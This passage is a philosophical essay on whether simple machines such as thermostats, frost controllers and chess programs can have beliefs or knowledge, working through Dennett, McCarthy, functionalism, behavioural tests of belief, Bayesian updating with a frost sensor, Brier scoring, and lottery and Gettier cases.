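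McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that all machinery has beliefs. He held that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which excludes telephones and light switches. Complexity is not the test, since cars are more complex than thermostats but it is hard to find any beliefs to ascribe to them. But if we tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will understand what is going to happen. McCarthy's draft *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983) cites the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy considered "think" the right word.

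He justifies including such easy cases by analogy with arithmetic. Nobody needs a number system to count no things or one thing, but mathematicians found that the system works best when it includes zero and one. A theory of belief should likewise cover the simplest cases, where we can check every ascription against a mechanism we fully understand.

McCarthy's comparison of thermostats to the number zero answers the charge that his theory puts minds everywhere, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that thermostats really have beliefs. Mathematicians may include zero because it makes their theory simpler, but Searle would say that whether something has a belief is a fact about it, which we can't settle by asking what makes a theory convenient. To decide between McCarthy and Searle, we need an account of what a belief is.

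### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defines a believer in the fullest sense as anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. To take this stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of predicting behavior. From the physical stance, we use the system's composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it.

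Dennett counts a machine as having beliefs only if assuming that it has them helps us predict what it will do. This rules out a lectern, even though it behaves just as it would if it believed that it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted above all to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit, so they don't help us predict anything. Assuming that a chess program wants to win and can see what threatens it does help. In a typical position many moves are legal but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and the assumption lets us pick these out. Few people could do so from the wiring or the code.

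Robert Nozick objected that this makes belief depend on the observer. If Martians could predict human behavior particle by particle, as an engineer can predict a thermostat, it would seem that we had no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors using indefinitely many different finger movements and vocal sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and what they have in common is visible only from the intentional stance. This is a good answer, but it doesn't separate people from thermostats, because the three beliefs McCarthy ascribes to a thermostat also capture something that differently built thermostats have in common.

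Dennett accepts this and holds that the difference is one of degree. The thermostat is barely a believer, because nothing in it has much to do with heat in particular. The same mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But we could add an eye that recognizes shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without reorganization, until it would be hard to imagine anything else that its states could be about. By this standard the frost controller is as poor a case as the thermostat, because it would work just as well connected to a smoke detector and a sprinkler.

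*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a sharper criterion, a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those behaviors. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some therefore unifies facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat closes its switch for the same mechanical reason every time, so attributing beliefs and wants to it unifies nothing. The frost controller fails the condition for the same reason. A greenhouse system might meet it if it responded to several kinds of evidence of cold and could also close vents, cover the seedlings or telephone the grower. The unity condition is probably the best available reason to exclude thermostats without excluding all machines.

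Other philosophers accept Dennett's method but want beliefs to be more than patterns that help us predict behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of real states inside a system, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence of gravity. That success doesn't make the system have those states, just as a driving licence doesn't make someone able to drive.

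### Dispositions, roles and representations

Dispositional accounts hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know nothing about what is in his head.

The standard difficulty with defining belief by behavior is that behavior also depends on desire. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Robert Stalnaker therefore defines belief and desire together. On his account, someone believes P if they are inclined to do what would usually get them what they want in a world where P and their other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude in *AI Wellbeing* that on such a view even a simple program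 trained by trial and error could have beliefs, if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. Eric Schwitzgebel's account is stricter because it includes dispositions to feel things, such as surprise on finding out that one was wrong. On his account, a machine that behaves and reasons as a believer would but feels nothing is at most a borderline believer.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, which includes its causes as well as its effects. Perception and inference typically produce a belief, and together with desires it typically produces intentions and, in creatures that talk, assertions. Psychofunctionalists add that we must learn the details of this role from the scientific study of how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. This makes the theory precise, but a machine organized differently from a person would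 then have no beliefs, however well it reasoned. Critics call this chauvinism, and the objection seems right if we want an account of belief that could apply to more than one kind of mind.

Representationalists hold that a system believes P only if it has an internal representation with the content P and uses it in the right way. Jerry Fodor thought these representations are like sentences, whose parts can be recombined, because anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Others think they are more like maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distances from the coast and the oasis at once, whereas a list of sentences would need a separate correction for each distance. Fred Dretske also required a believer to have many such representations, connected with each other and acquired partly through learning. By this standard, the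 magnetic bacteria he discussed don't believe anything, even if they represent the direction of safe water, as they do on one reading of their function.

The table applies these accounts to the frost sensor, the controller, and a conventional chess program that stores the position of every piece and searches through possible moves.

| Account | Sensor | Controller | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
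| Intentional stance | No, its design already predicts the alarm | Barely, for the same reason | Yes |
| Dispositions to act | No, sounding is all it does | Yes, if it has the goal of preventing frost damage | Yes |
| Functional role | No, the alarm combines with no goals | In part: it has a cause and an effect but no inference | Mostly |
| Psychofunctionalism | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Fodor's representationalism | No | No, its one signal has no reusable parts | Yes, about the position of the pieces |

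The accounts disagree about the controller mainly because it acts appropriately but has almost no internal organization. They can also disagree about which beliefs a system has. Dennett described a chess program that nearly always tried to get its queen out early. Nothing in the program represented that aim, and the tendency came from many separate features of its design. A dispositional account allows us to say that the program believes it should get its queen out early, but a strict representationalist must deny this. The representationalist could allow implicit beliefs that nothing in the system encodes, but if a pattern of behavior is enough for those, the theory is hard to distinguish from its rivals.

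Some recent systems satisfy nearly all of these accounts. In a simulated town called Smallville, researchers gave each character a language model and a file of English sentences recording what it had observed and wanted. One character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in such a file count as beliefs and desires even on Fodor's account, because they can be true or false and help cause the character's actions. The argument is strong for anything written in the file, but it does not apply to what the language model itself encodes, which researchers need other methods to find.

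### Acceptance as a test of belief

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of belief that needs neither a reading of a system's internal states nor its own testimony, which could be a lie. In their terms, an agent accepts a claim φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. If D is the agent's actual decision, and D(φ) and D(not-φ) are the decisions it would make after those two observations, then it accepts φ when

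D = D(φ) and D(φ) ≠ D(not-φ).

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses the same two conditions to define belief and illustrates them with a game. One player, S, is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat. The other player, T, sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. Suppose S is weak but defends, and T holds back. T would also have held back if it had observed that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T accepts that S is strong, and because S is weak, T has a false belief.

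If we can control what an agent observes, we can test whether it accepts a proposition φ. We record what it does normally, what it does when given the information that φ is true, and what it does when given the information that φ is false, then compare the three decisions. When the alarm sounds, the frost controller turns on the heater. It would do the same if it observed frost and would leave the heater off if it observed that there was none, so it accepts that there is frost.

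But the controller's only source of information is the wire. To let it "observe" frost, we have to send it the alarm signal, which assumes that the signal means frost. We must therefore settle what an agent's inputs mean before the test can show which of several claims the agent accepts. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* also limits the term "agent" to systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. If someone connected the controller's output to a cooling fan, the controller would still turn the fan on in frost, so it is not an agent by this definition.

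Under this test, an agent accepts neither a claim nor its denial if the claim makes no difference to what the agent does. The controller behaves the same way whether the grower is at home or away, so D(φ) and D(not-φ) are equal. This is the right result for the controller, but it may not be for a person. An American who never travels can believe that there is at least one church in Nice without ever having occasion to act on that belief. We could create an occasion by offering a prize for the right answer, but nobody will have done so for many of an agent's beliefs, and those beliefs can't be identified from its ordinary behavior.

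Acceptance can also differ from belief when the claim does affect action. Suppose the grower thinks frost unlikely but turns on the heater to be safe. They would also have turned it on if they had observed frost, and left it off if they had observed that there was none. By the definition, they accept that there is frost, though they believe that there probably isn't. Philosophers have long used "acceptance" for something like this. Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists often accept a theory as a basis for research without believing that it is literally true. Michael Bratman gives the reverse case, in which someone believes that a ladder is stable but, because a fall would be serious, doesn't rely on it until they have checked. The behavioral test measures what an agent is prepared to act on, which depends on the stakes as well as on what it believes.

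A related approach is to intervene on the belief itself. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) measures how necessary a belief was for an action by the probability that the agent would not have acted as it did if we had made the belief false at the last moment it changed. It measures the belief's sufficiency by the probability that the agent does act that way when we make the belief true. The two measures differ when an agent has more than one reason to act. If a second sensor would have turned on the heater anyway, the first sensor's alarm was sufficient but not necessary. Both measures come in degrees, unlike Ward's yes-or-no definition, but to use them we have to know which state to change.

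### Using information to guide action

Most of these accounts count an information-carrying state as a belief only if the system uses it, or is ready to use it, to guide what it does. The controller is therefore a better candidate than the sensor, even though it is the sensor that touches the cold. An exception is Declan Smithies's view that to believe is to be disposed to feel conviction, which would exclude both.

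Guiding action is not enough to make a state a belief, because goals guide action too. The temperature someone sets on a thermostat affects the heating as much as the thermostat's reading does. But if the room is colder than the setting, the room needs to change, whereas if the room is colder than the reading, the reading is wrong. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match a desire.

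A state can be a belief even when it isn't currently guiding action. McCarthy would like to say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because this helps whoever repairs it. He justifies this by saying that we can regard the parts as a broken temperature control system rather than as a mere collection of parts. Similarly, a recently paralyzed person still believes that it is raining, though they can no longer reach for an umbrella. In both cases the state would guide action if the damage were repaired. If nobody had ever connected the frost sensor to a controller, its alarm would carry the same information about the weather, but we would not have this reason to call it a belief.

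## Bayesian updating, and whether degrees of belief can replace knowledge

When the alarm sounds, the frost controller turns on the heater as if frost were certain, though about one alarm in three is false. An agent that allowed for the sensor's errors would instead have a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule specifies how credences should change as evidence comes in. Some people conclude that an agent whose credences follow this rule doesn't need knowledge as a separate concept.

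### Bayes' rule and the frost sensor

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Frost comes on 10% of nights, so before the grower hears anything, the odds of frost are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. We also need the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The sensor sounds on 95% of frosty nights and 5% of frost-free nights, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The rule is

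posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

An alarm therefore raises the odds of frost to 19 × 1/9, or 19 to 9, which is a credence of 19/28, or 0.679. Counting nights gives the same answer. In 1,000 nights, about 100 will have frost, and the alarm will sound on 95 of them. It will also sound on about 45 of the 900 nights without frost. That makes 140 alarms, and 95/140 is 0.679.

Bayesian updating means replacing the prior credence of 0.10 with this new one. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also sounds, we multiply the odds by 19 again, which gives odds of 361 to 9 and a credence of 0.976. If there is only one sensor and it stays silent, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.95, and the credence falls from 0.10 to about 0.006.

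Multiplying by 19 twice is correct only if the two sensors err independently. If they share wiring that gets damp, a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other more likely, so the second alarm should raise the credence by less. Hearing a second loudspeaker on the first sensor's wire should leave the credence at 0.679.

If we take logarithms, we can add evidence instead of multiplying. An alarm adds log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits, to the logarithm of the odds, whatever those odds were before. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation, recommends this form mainly because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 in frost gets the same 4.2 bits from an alarm as the grower, but ends up with a credence of 0.95.

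### What makes an alarm evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how much the alarm depends on frost, but it doesn't explain how the dependence comes about. Yudkowsky's *What is Evidence?* defines evidence as an event that is "entangled" with whatever we want to know about, meaning that links of cause and effect make their states correlated. (This isn't quantum entanglement.) His example is the same untied shoelace he uses in his essay on truth. The light reaching your eye is evidence about the lace because it would have been different if the lace were tied.

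A machine that beeps when you enter the winning lottery numbers is no help if it also beeps when you enter losing ones, because its beep then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Light from the shoelace also falls on rocks, but a rock ends up in much the same state whether or not the lace is tied, so you can't learn about the lace by examining the rock. Photographic film changes with the light, so a photo of the lace is evidence of whether it is tied. Your belief is also evidence if your eyes and brain are working, and you can pass that evidence on by telling a friend over the phone. Yudkowsky infers that if you would believe something whatever you saw, your belief is no evidence for it.

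Two things can be causally linked without one being informative about the other. One commenter on the essay imagines two cards from a standard deck lying face down. Someone looks at both and will build a monument on the moon if and only if they are the same color. The card on the right is one of the causes of whether the monument gets built. But if we turn it over and it is red, the probability of a monument is still 25/51. The card becomes informative only once we also know the color of the other one. Updating by Bayes' rule depends on the likelihood ratio, and cause and effect explain how a physical system such as a sensor can come to have a useful one.

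### How to score a map made of probabilities

After one alarm, the grower's credence in frost is 0.679. That credence can't be true in the way that the belief "there is frost" can, because there either is frost or there isn't. In *Qualitatively Confused*, Yudkowsky suggests calling a credence more or less accurate instead. If snow is white, a credence of 0.7 that it is white is more accurate than 0.6 and less accurate than 0.8. He measures accuracy by the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what is the case. A credence of 0.7 scores about −0.5 bits if snow is white and about −1.7 bits if it isn't, and the best possible score is 0.

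Weather forecasters have long used another measure. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring system that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to predict something other than what they expected. The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability:

Brier score = average of (credence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.) Suppose an agent's credence is p but it reports q. By its own lights, it should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. The agent therefore can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

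A set of credences is calibrated if claims given probability x turn out true in a fraction x of cases. An agent can be calibrated without learning anything about a particular night, though many people treat calibration as the main test of credences. The table compares three ways of forecasting frost at the greenhouse.

| Method | Credence after alarm | Credence after silence | Calibrated? | Brier score |
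|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.090 |
| Update on the sensor by Bayes' rule | 0.679 | 0.006 | Yes | 0.036 |
| Treat the sensor as infallible | 1 | 0 | No | 0.050 |

Someone who always answers 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, because frost does come on 10% of nights. The difference between this method and Bayesian updating is that updating separates likely frosts from unlikely ones. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives a formula that makes this explicit:

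expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster gets by always giving the base rate, and here that score is 0.090. The two calibrated methods have no miscalibration, so the whole improvement from 0.090 to 0.036 comes from discrimination.

The grower who treats the sensor as infallible gets a better Brier score than the one who ignores it, despite being badly overconfident, since frost is present after only 68% of the alarms. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns more generally that a low score doesn't show good calibration, and that scores shouldn't be compared between data sets. Where frost comes on 1% of nights, for example, someone who always answers 0.01 would score 0.0099 without a sensor.

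Brier's own data show overconfidence. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only half the times the forecaster had put the probability of rain at 80% or more. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, so the forecasts were informative, but a user would have had to adjust the numbers before relying on them.

With these measures we can compare an agent's probabilities with the facts, much as we do with an ordinary belief. Accuracy depends on whether there is frost, not on how confident the agent feels. But we have to look at many nights to see that updating is the better method, because on a frost-free night with a false alarm, the grower who updates correctly does worse than the one who always answers 0.10.

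### The argument that justification is a human concern

In 2012, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, used Bayesian updating to argue against the traditional analysis of knowledge. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. An AI would have degrees of belief, not all-or-nothing beliefs.
2. It would set each degree of belief by Bayes' rule, according to the strength of its justification.
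3. So for an AI, how strongly it believes a claim and how well justified the claim is would never differ.
4. They can differ only in irrational beings such as humans.
5. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief treats justification and belief as separate conditions, so it is a human-centered definition and not a useful one.

This view is partly right. A person can believe in a cure because they badly want it to work, or refuse to believe a diagnosis that the evidence supports. The justification condition exists partly to deal with such cases, which would never arise for an agent that always believed exactly as much as its evidence warranted.

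Even so, the last step doesn't follow. If an ideal agent meets one condition whenever it meets another, the definition has a redundant part for that agent, but it can still give the right answer. The argument also doesn't show that the truth condition is redundant. If both sensors sound by mistake on a night without frost, an ideal agent's credence of 0.976 in frost is fully justified, but nobody would say that the agent knows there is frost.

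The second premise is doubtful as well, because an agent's credence depends on its prior as well as on the strength of its evidence. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a medical condition affects one person in 15,000, and a certain sign is ten times as likely in people who have it. A likelihood ratio of 10 makes the sign fairly strong evidence, but a doctor who sees it should still have a very low credence that the patient has the condition, with odds of only about 1 to 1,500.

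A defender could reply that the prior also counts as justification, since it summarizes earlier evidence. This is reasonable for the greenhouse, where the 10% figure comes from weather records. But someone who learns from weather records must start with some opinion about how often frost occurs, and if we trace the updating back far enough, we reach a prior that no evidence supports. Two agents could then have the same evidence, both follow Bayes' rule, and still disagree because they started with different priors. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether those priors were justified.

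*On Justified Credence* describes a simpler case in which someone has the right credence without being justified in having it. Suppose a person is irrationally disposed to give a certain claim a credence of 0.4 regardless of the evidence, and is always certain that this is the ideal credence. Occasionally the evidence will support 0.4, and the credence will then be right but not justified, because the person would have had it anyway. Logins (2022), in *The Paradox of Graded Justification*, questions the second premise on different grounds, arguing that we would do better to give up the common assumption that justification comes in degrees. If Logins is right, justification can't be the same thing as a degree of belief.

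The reply that came up first in the LessWrong discussion was that no AI could do exact Bayesian updating, because it would take too much computation. An agent that considers n yes-or-no questions at once may need a probability for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers. With 30 questions that is about a billion, and with 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system has to use shortcuts, so its credences will sometimes differ from what its evidence supports. One participant pointed out that a digital camera sometimes detects faces where there are none, as people do, but on quite different occasions. (An ideal agent would also have to be certain of every logical truth, which no real one is.)

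An argument restricted to ideal AIs would not apply to actual machines, though ideal AIs may be worth studying even if nobody can build one. If actual machines too can have more or less confidence than their evidence supports, it makes sense to ask whether that confidence is justified. The exceptions are very simple systems, such as a controller that considers only frost and no frost. It can apply Bayes' rule exactly with a few multiplications, though somebody still has to give it a prior. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models update in anything like this way.

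### When every hypothesis is false

The theorems showing that Bayesian updating leads to the truth in the long run assume that the agent gave the true hypothesis some probability at the start. An agent that didn't can become certain of something false.

Suppose a controller has to learn how often frost occurs at a new site. Its designer has given it only two hypotheses, that frost comes on 10% of nights or on 40%, with a credence of 0.5 in each. The true figure is 20%. After 200 nights there will have been about 40 frosts. That record is improbable on either hypothesis, but it is some 12,000 times as probable on the first as on the second. The controller has updated correctly every night, yet its credence in the false hypothesis that frost comes on 10% of nights is now above 0.9999. Further data will only make it more confident.

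The controller has settled on the hypothesis that is closer to the truth in the relevant sense, which is useful. But we should take its credence to mean that this is almost certainly the best of the hypotheses it considered, not that the hypothesis is almost certainly true. The controller can't add this qualification itself unless somebody has designed it to detect when all of its hypotheses predict badly.

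Richard Ngo, who writes about artificial intelligence, thinks that we mostly reason with models, which have degrees of truth, whereas Bayesians assign credences to propositions that are either true or false. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it isn't fully true, but it would be absurd to call it simply false. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth, and Aristotle's is further still. If we had to assign each theory a probability of being exactly true, all three probabilities would be close to zero, and they wouldn't show how much closer to the truth some of the theories are than others.

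Ngo also argues that a good model can have consequences that sound ridiculous. Treating the Earth as a sphere is useful, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its center, and therefore that there are no mountains. Many models also don't translate into propositions at all. If one connection in a neural network has a strength of 0.3, we can't infer that anything in the world has the value 0.3. Ngo concludes that Bayesian reasoning is suited to the special case in which we have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true.

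Critics reply that degrees of truth don't help with these examples. If a shop is roughly 500 meters away, we should ask how large the error is in meters. The statement "the shop is between 450 and 550 meters away" is either true or false, and we can have a credence in it. This reply works well for the shop but less well for a theory such as general relativity, because nobody has a complete list of the ways in which it is approximate. However, Ngo admits he has no definition of a degree of truth. For now, his objection is more convincing as evidence of a limit on what credences can express than as a case for replacing them.

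### High credence without knowledge

The problems so far have involved unjustified or inaccurate credences. But an agent can have a high, fully justified credence in a true claim and still not seem to know it.

Suppose you have one ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. The organizers have made the draw but not announced the result. Your credence that your ticket has lost should be 0.999, much higher than the grower's credence in frost after two alarms. But even if your ticket has in fact lost, most people would deny that you already know it. You come to know it when you read the winning number in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint such numbers more than one time in a thousand. The newspaper therefore gives you something other than a higher probability.

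Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, argues that in such cases a high credence isn't even an outright belief. In his version, Lottie has one of 10,000 lottery tickets and cautiously avoids forming a belief about whether it will lose. She does believe that its chance of losing is 0.9999, and she bets accordingly. Then her ticket wins. According to Williamson, Lottie was not mistaken about anything, because the chance really was 0.9999. If her high credence had been a belief that the ticket would lose, she would have been mistaken.

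Williamson holds that believing something outright means being disposed to use it as a premise when deciding what to do. Lottie's premise is that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing, not that it will lose. Similarly, a juror may become increasingly confident that the accused is guilty while keeping an open mind until the closing arguments.

This has an odd consequence for the greenhouse. Suppose that heating for a night costs $20, and that an unheated frost kills $100 worth of seedlings. A sophisticated controller that calculates credences should turn on the heater whenever its credence in frost is above 0.2, so it will heat after an alarm and not after silence. The original controller does exactly the same. But the sophisticated controller relies on a probability of frost, while the original acts as though frost were simply a fact. If either of them has an outright belief that there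 is frost, it is the cruder one. (Williamson says that the reasoning need not be in words and that animals can do it, but a single wire and a switch may well be too little.)

Luck is a separate problem. Suppose the sensor jams one afternoon with its alarm on. That evening the grower turns on the loudspeaker, hears the alarm, and correctly updates from 0.10 to 0.679 based on the sensor's excellent record. The grower also hears the alarm from a second sensor, which has jammed in the same way, and updates to 0.976. There happens to be frost. The case resembles Russell's stopped clock. The grower has reasoned perfectly and has a high credence in a true claim, but the alarms would have sounded on a warm night too.

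A careful Bayesian would allow for this possibility. If the grower thinks there is a 1% chance that a sensor is jammed with its alarm on, a single alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 16 instead of 19, and the grower's credence in frost rises to 0.64 instead of 0.679. This is an improvement, but on nights when the sensor is jammed and there is frost, the grower will still be right by accident, though somewhat less confident.

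Some Bayesians think that our reaction to Gettier cases is a mistake about probability. Smith inferred that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. This is true if Jones gets the job and has ten coins, but also if anyone else with ten coins gets it, so Smith should be slightly more confident of it than of the claim about Jones. That is correct, and it explains why Smith's credence was reasonable, but the objection was that Smith lacked knowledge, and nobody had denied that his credence was reasonable.

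### Doing without the word, or without truth

One response is to stop asking what agents know. We can describe the grower's prior, the likelihood ratio of the alarm, the resulting credence and its accuracy, and it isn't obvious that this leaves anything out. In *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes*, Schwarz suspects that there is no such thing as ungraded belief. The paper compares beliefs to earthquakes, which vary in strength and which we place on a partly conventional scale. It would be strange to think that there were also earthquakes with no magnitude, and to ask how they were related to the others.

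Williamson doubts that people naturally have credences at all. Offering someone a long series of strange bets may create a pattern of probabilities that wasn't there before. He also points out that credences are awkward to reason with. Someone who believes "A or B" and "not A" can conclude B. But if they have a credence of 0.8 in each of the first two claims, their credence in B could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Outright beliefs let an agent draw conclusions without keeping track of everything else.

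That is a good reason to think people need outright beliefs, but engineers can build a machine that stores probabilities explicitly, so the proposal to drop "knowledge" is still worth considering for machines. Its weakness is that we would soon want the concept back. Suppose two growers both have a credence of 0.976 in frost, but one has working sensors and the other's are jammed. We should ask the first about the weather and not the second, even though their priors, updating and accuracy that night are the same. To describe the difference, we have to mention how their credences are connected to the frost, which is much of what people use the word "know" for.

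A 2026 proposal on LessWrong was to keep the word "knowledge" but drop the requirement of truth, at least for agents with limited time and information. In the example, a guide has led groups across a frozen lake every February for twenty years. After the usual checks, the guide says "I know the ice is safe" and takes a group across. Half an hour later, on the way back, the ice breaks because of a hidden flaw that nobody could reasonably have found. Without the flaw, the guide would have had the same evidence and acted in the same way. According to the proposal, we should attribute the same knowledge in both cases, because a hidden fact can't affect the quality of the guide's reasoning. Saying "I know" tells others that they can rely on something, given what is at stake, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify when a credence is high enough for that.

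The last point is a good one, but the example shows only that we shouldn't blame the guide, not that knowledge can be false. After the accident, a sensible guide would say "I thought I knew the ice was safe", not "I knew it was safe, and it wasn't". The proposal would also mean that physicists in 1850 knew that Newton's theory of gravity was true and that physicists today know that it is false.

I can be uncertain about whether someone knows something, just as I can be uncertain about anything else. If my credence that the ice is safe is 0.9, my credence that the guide knows it is safe should be at most 0.9, because knowledge requires truth. One motive for replacing knowledge with degrees of belief is the worry that this requirement means we can never tell whether we have knowledge, but that worry wrongly assumes that telling requires certainty.

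### Setting a threshold

Another option is to count an agent as believing a claim if its credence is above some threshold, such as 0.95, and as knowing the claim if the belief is also true and meets whatever else knowledge requires. A version of this idea, the Lockean thesis, is that it is rational to believe something outright if and only if it is rational to have a high enough credence in it. With a threshold of 0.95, the grower could believe that there is frost after two alarms but not after one.

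Any threshold below 1 leads to inconsistent beliefs in a large enough lottery. In our lottery of 1,000 tickets, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 would believe of each ticket that it has lost. It would also believe that one of them has won, and these beliefs can't all be true. The usual remedy is to say that an agent can rationally believe each of several claims without being justified in believing them all together. This is defensible, since small risks of error add up. But it removes the main advantage of outright beliefs, which is that we can combine them without calculating probabilities.

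Raising the threshold to 1 is no better. An agent with a credence of 1 in a claim can't lower it by Bayes' rule, whatever it observes, so an agent that requires certainty for belief should have almost no beliefs about the weather. Williamson argues that even a credence of 1 isn't enough. Indira considers an infinite series of tosses of a fair coin. The probability that tails comes up at least once is 1, and so is her credence, but she doesn't rule out that every toss lands heads. Every particular infinite sequence has a probability of 0, so if she ruled out everything with a probability of 0, she would rule out every way the tosses could go.

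Ordinary language doesn't supply a threshold either. A fan who is asked which team they think will win the league may name the most likely one, even if they give it only a 30% chance. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre take such examples to show that the everyday notion of belief is weak. Williamson replies that the fan is being asked to choose among competing answers, and that "believe" means much more in other contexts. A preacher who tells a congregation to believe that they can be saved is asking them to do more than consider it likely.

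### Adding a condition on how the credence arose

A more promising approach is to keep credences and add a condition about their source. Reliabilists would require a credence to come from a process that tends to produce accurate ones. This excludes the jammed sensor, whose alarm is the same in frost and in warm weather. It doesn't exclude the lottery belief, because someone who always believes that their ticket has lost will be right 999 times out of 1,000, which is more reliable than most instruments.

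Other philosophers require that a belief be safe, meaning that the agent could not easily have been wrong in forming it as they did. The belief based on the jammed sensor fails this test too, since the grower would have been wrong on a slightly warmer night. The lottery belief also fails, on a natural understanding of "easily". Your ticket could have won if a few balls had rolled differently, and your belief that it had lost would then have been false. A win is improbable, but the situation in which it happens is very similar to the actual one.

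But the view that an unlikely error can still be an easy one makes it hard to get knowledge from noisy instruments. When two independent sensors sound, there is no frost about one time in 41. If these errors come from random electrical noise, the grower is like someone with a ticket in a 41-ticket lottery, and on this view never knows that there is frost. One could reply that a false alarm calls for an explanation, such as damp, whereas a winning ticket doesn't, because some ticket had to win. That is plausible when damp causes the false alarm, but less so when noise does. In any case, safety can't simply be a matter of probability, or the belief that one's ticket is a losing one would count as safe.

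### Credences as knowledge

Sarah Moss's more radical solution is that credences can themselves be knowledge. Easwaran (2018) explains the idea in a review of Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge*. We usually think of what someone believes as a proposition, which we can represent as the set of possible situations in which it is true. For Moss, what someone believes is a set of probability spaces, each consisting of some possible situations and the probabilities assigned to them. To believe that frost is more likely than not is to have credences that match one of the spaces in which frost has a probability above 0.5, as the grower's do after one alarm.

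Moss holds that a probabilistic belief can be knowledge. You might know that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left, and this would be enough to make turning right irrational. The traditional analysis has trouble here, because you don't know any ordinary fact about where the restaurant is. Similarly, a controller with a credence of 0.679 could know that there is probably frost, even though one alarm isn't enough for it to know that there is frost.

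The obvious objection to probabilistic knowledge is that knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know what isn't true. The restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so it isn't clear what would make "it is probably to the left" true. Moss considers whether some objective probability could do this and concludes that none can. According to Easwaran, she ends up with a sort of expressivism, in which calling a probabilistic belief true is, roughly, expressing agreement with it rather than reporting that it matches something in the world. This keeps knowledge factive but gives up the correspondence theory for probabilistic beliefs. That is a significant drawback for a machine, since whether its state was true would depend on the outlook of whoever was assessing it.

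Moss also has to explain ordinary knowledge. On her account, strictly speaking, Easwaran can know that Paris is the largest city in Europe only if his credences leave no possibility that London is larger. Moss says that we speak loosely when we attribute such knowledge, as when we say that a meeting starts at three o'clock. We mean that the person's credences are close enough to certainty for present purposes. Easwaran finds this more appealing than a threshold.

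Williamson's treatment of Lottie suggests a more cautious alternative, in which she knows an ordinary fact about the lottery, that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing. The grower can likewise know that about 68% of the sensor's alarms occur on frosty nights, which is true or false in the same way as any other claim about the greenhouse. This probably covers most of what we want to say about instruments, since their error rates are measurable facts. It is less helpful for the restaurant, where there may be no relevant frequency or chance to know about.

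Both proposals require more than having the right number. The grower with the jammed sensor also has a credence of 0.679, but the alarm would have sounded in any weather, so it would be strange to say that this grower knows there is probably frost. If credences can be knowledge, they too must depend in the right way on what they are about.

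## Knowledge as correlation between a machine's state and its environment

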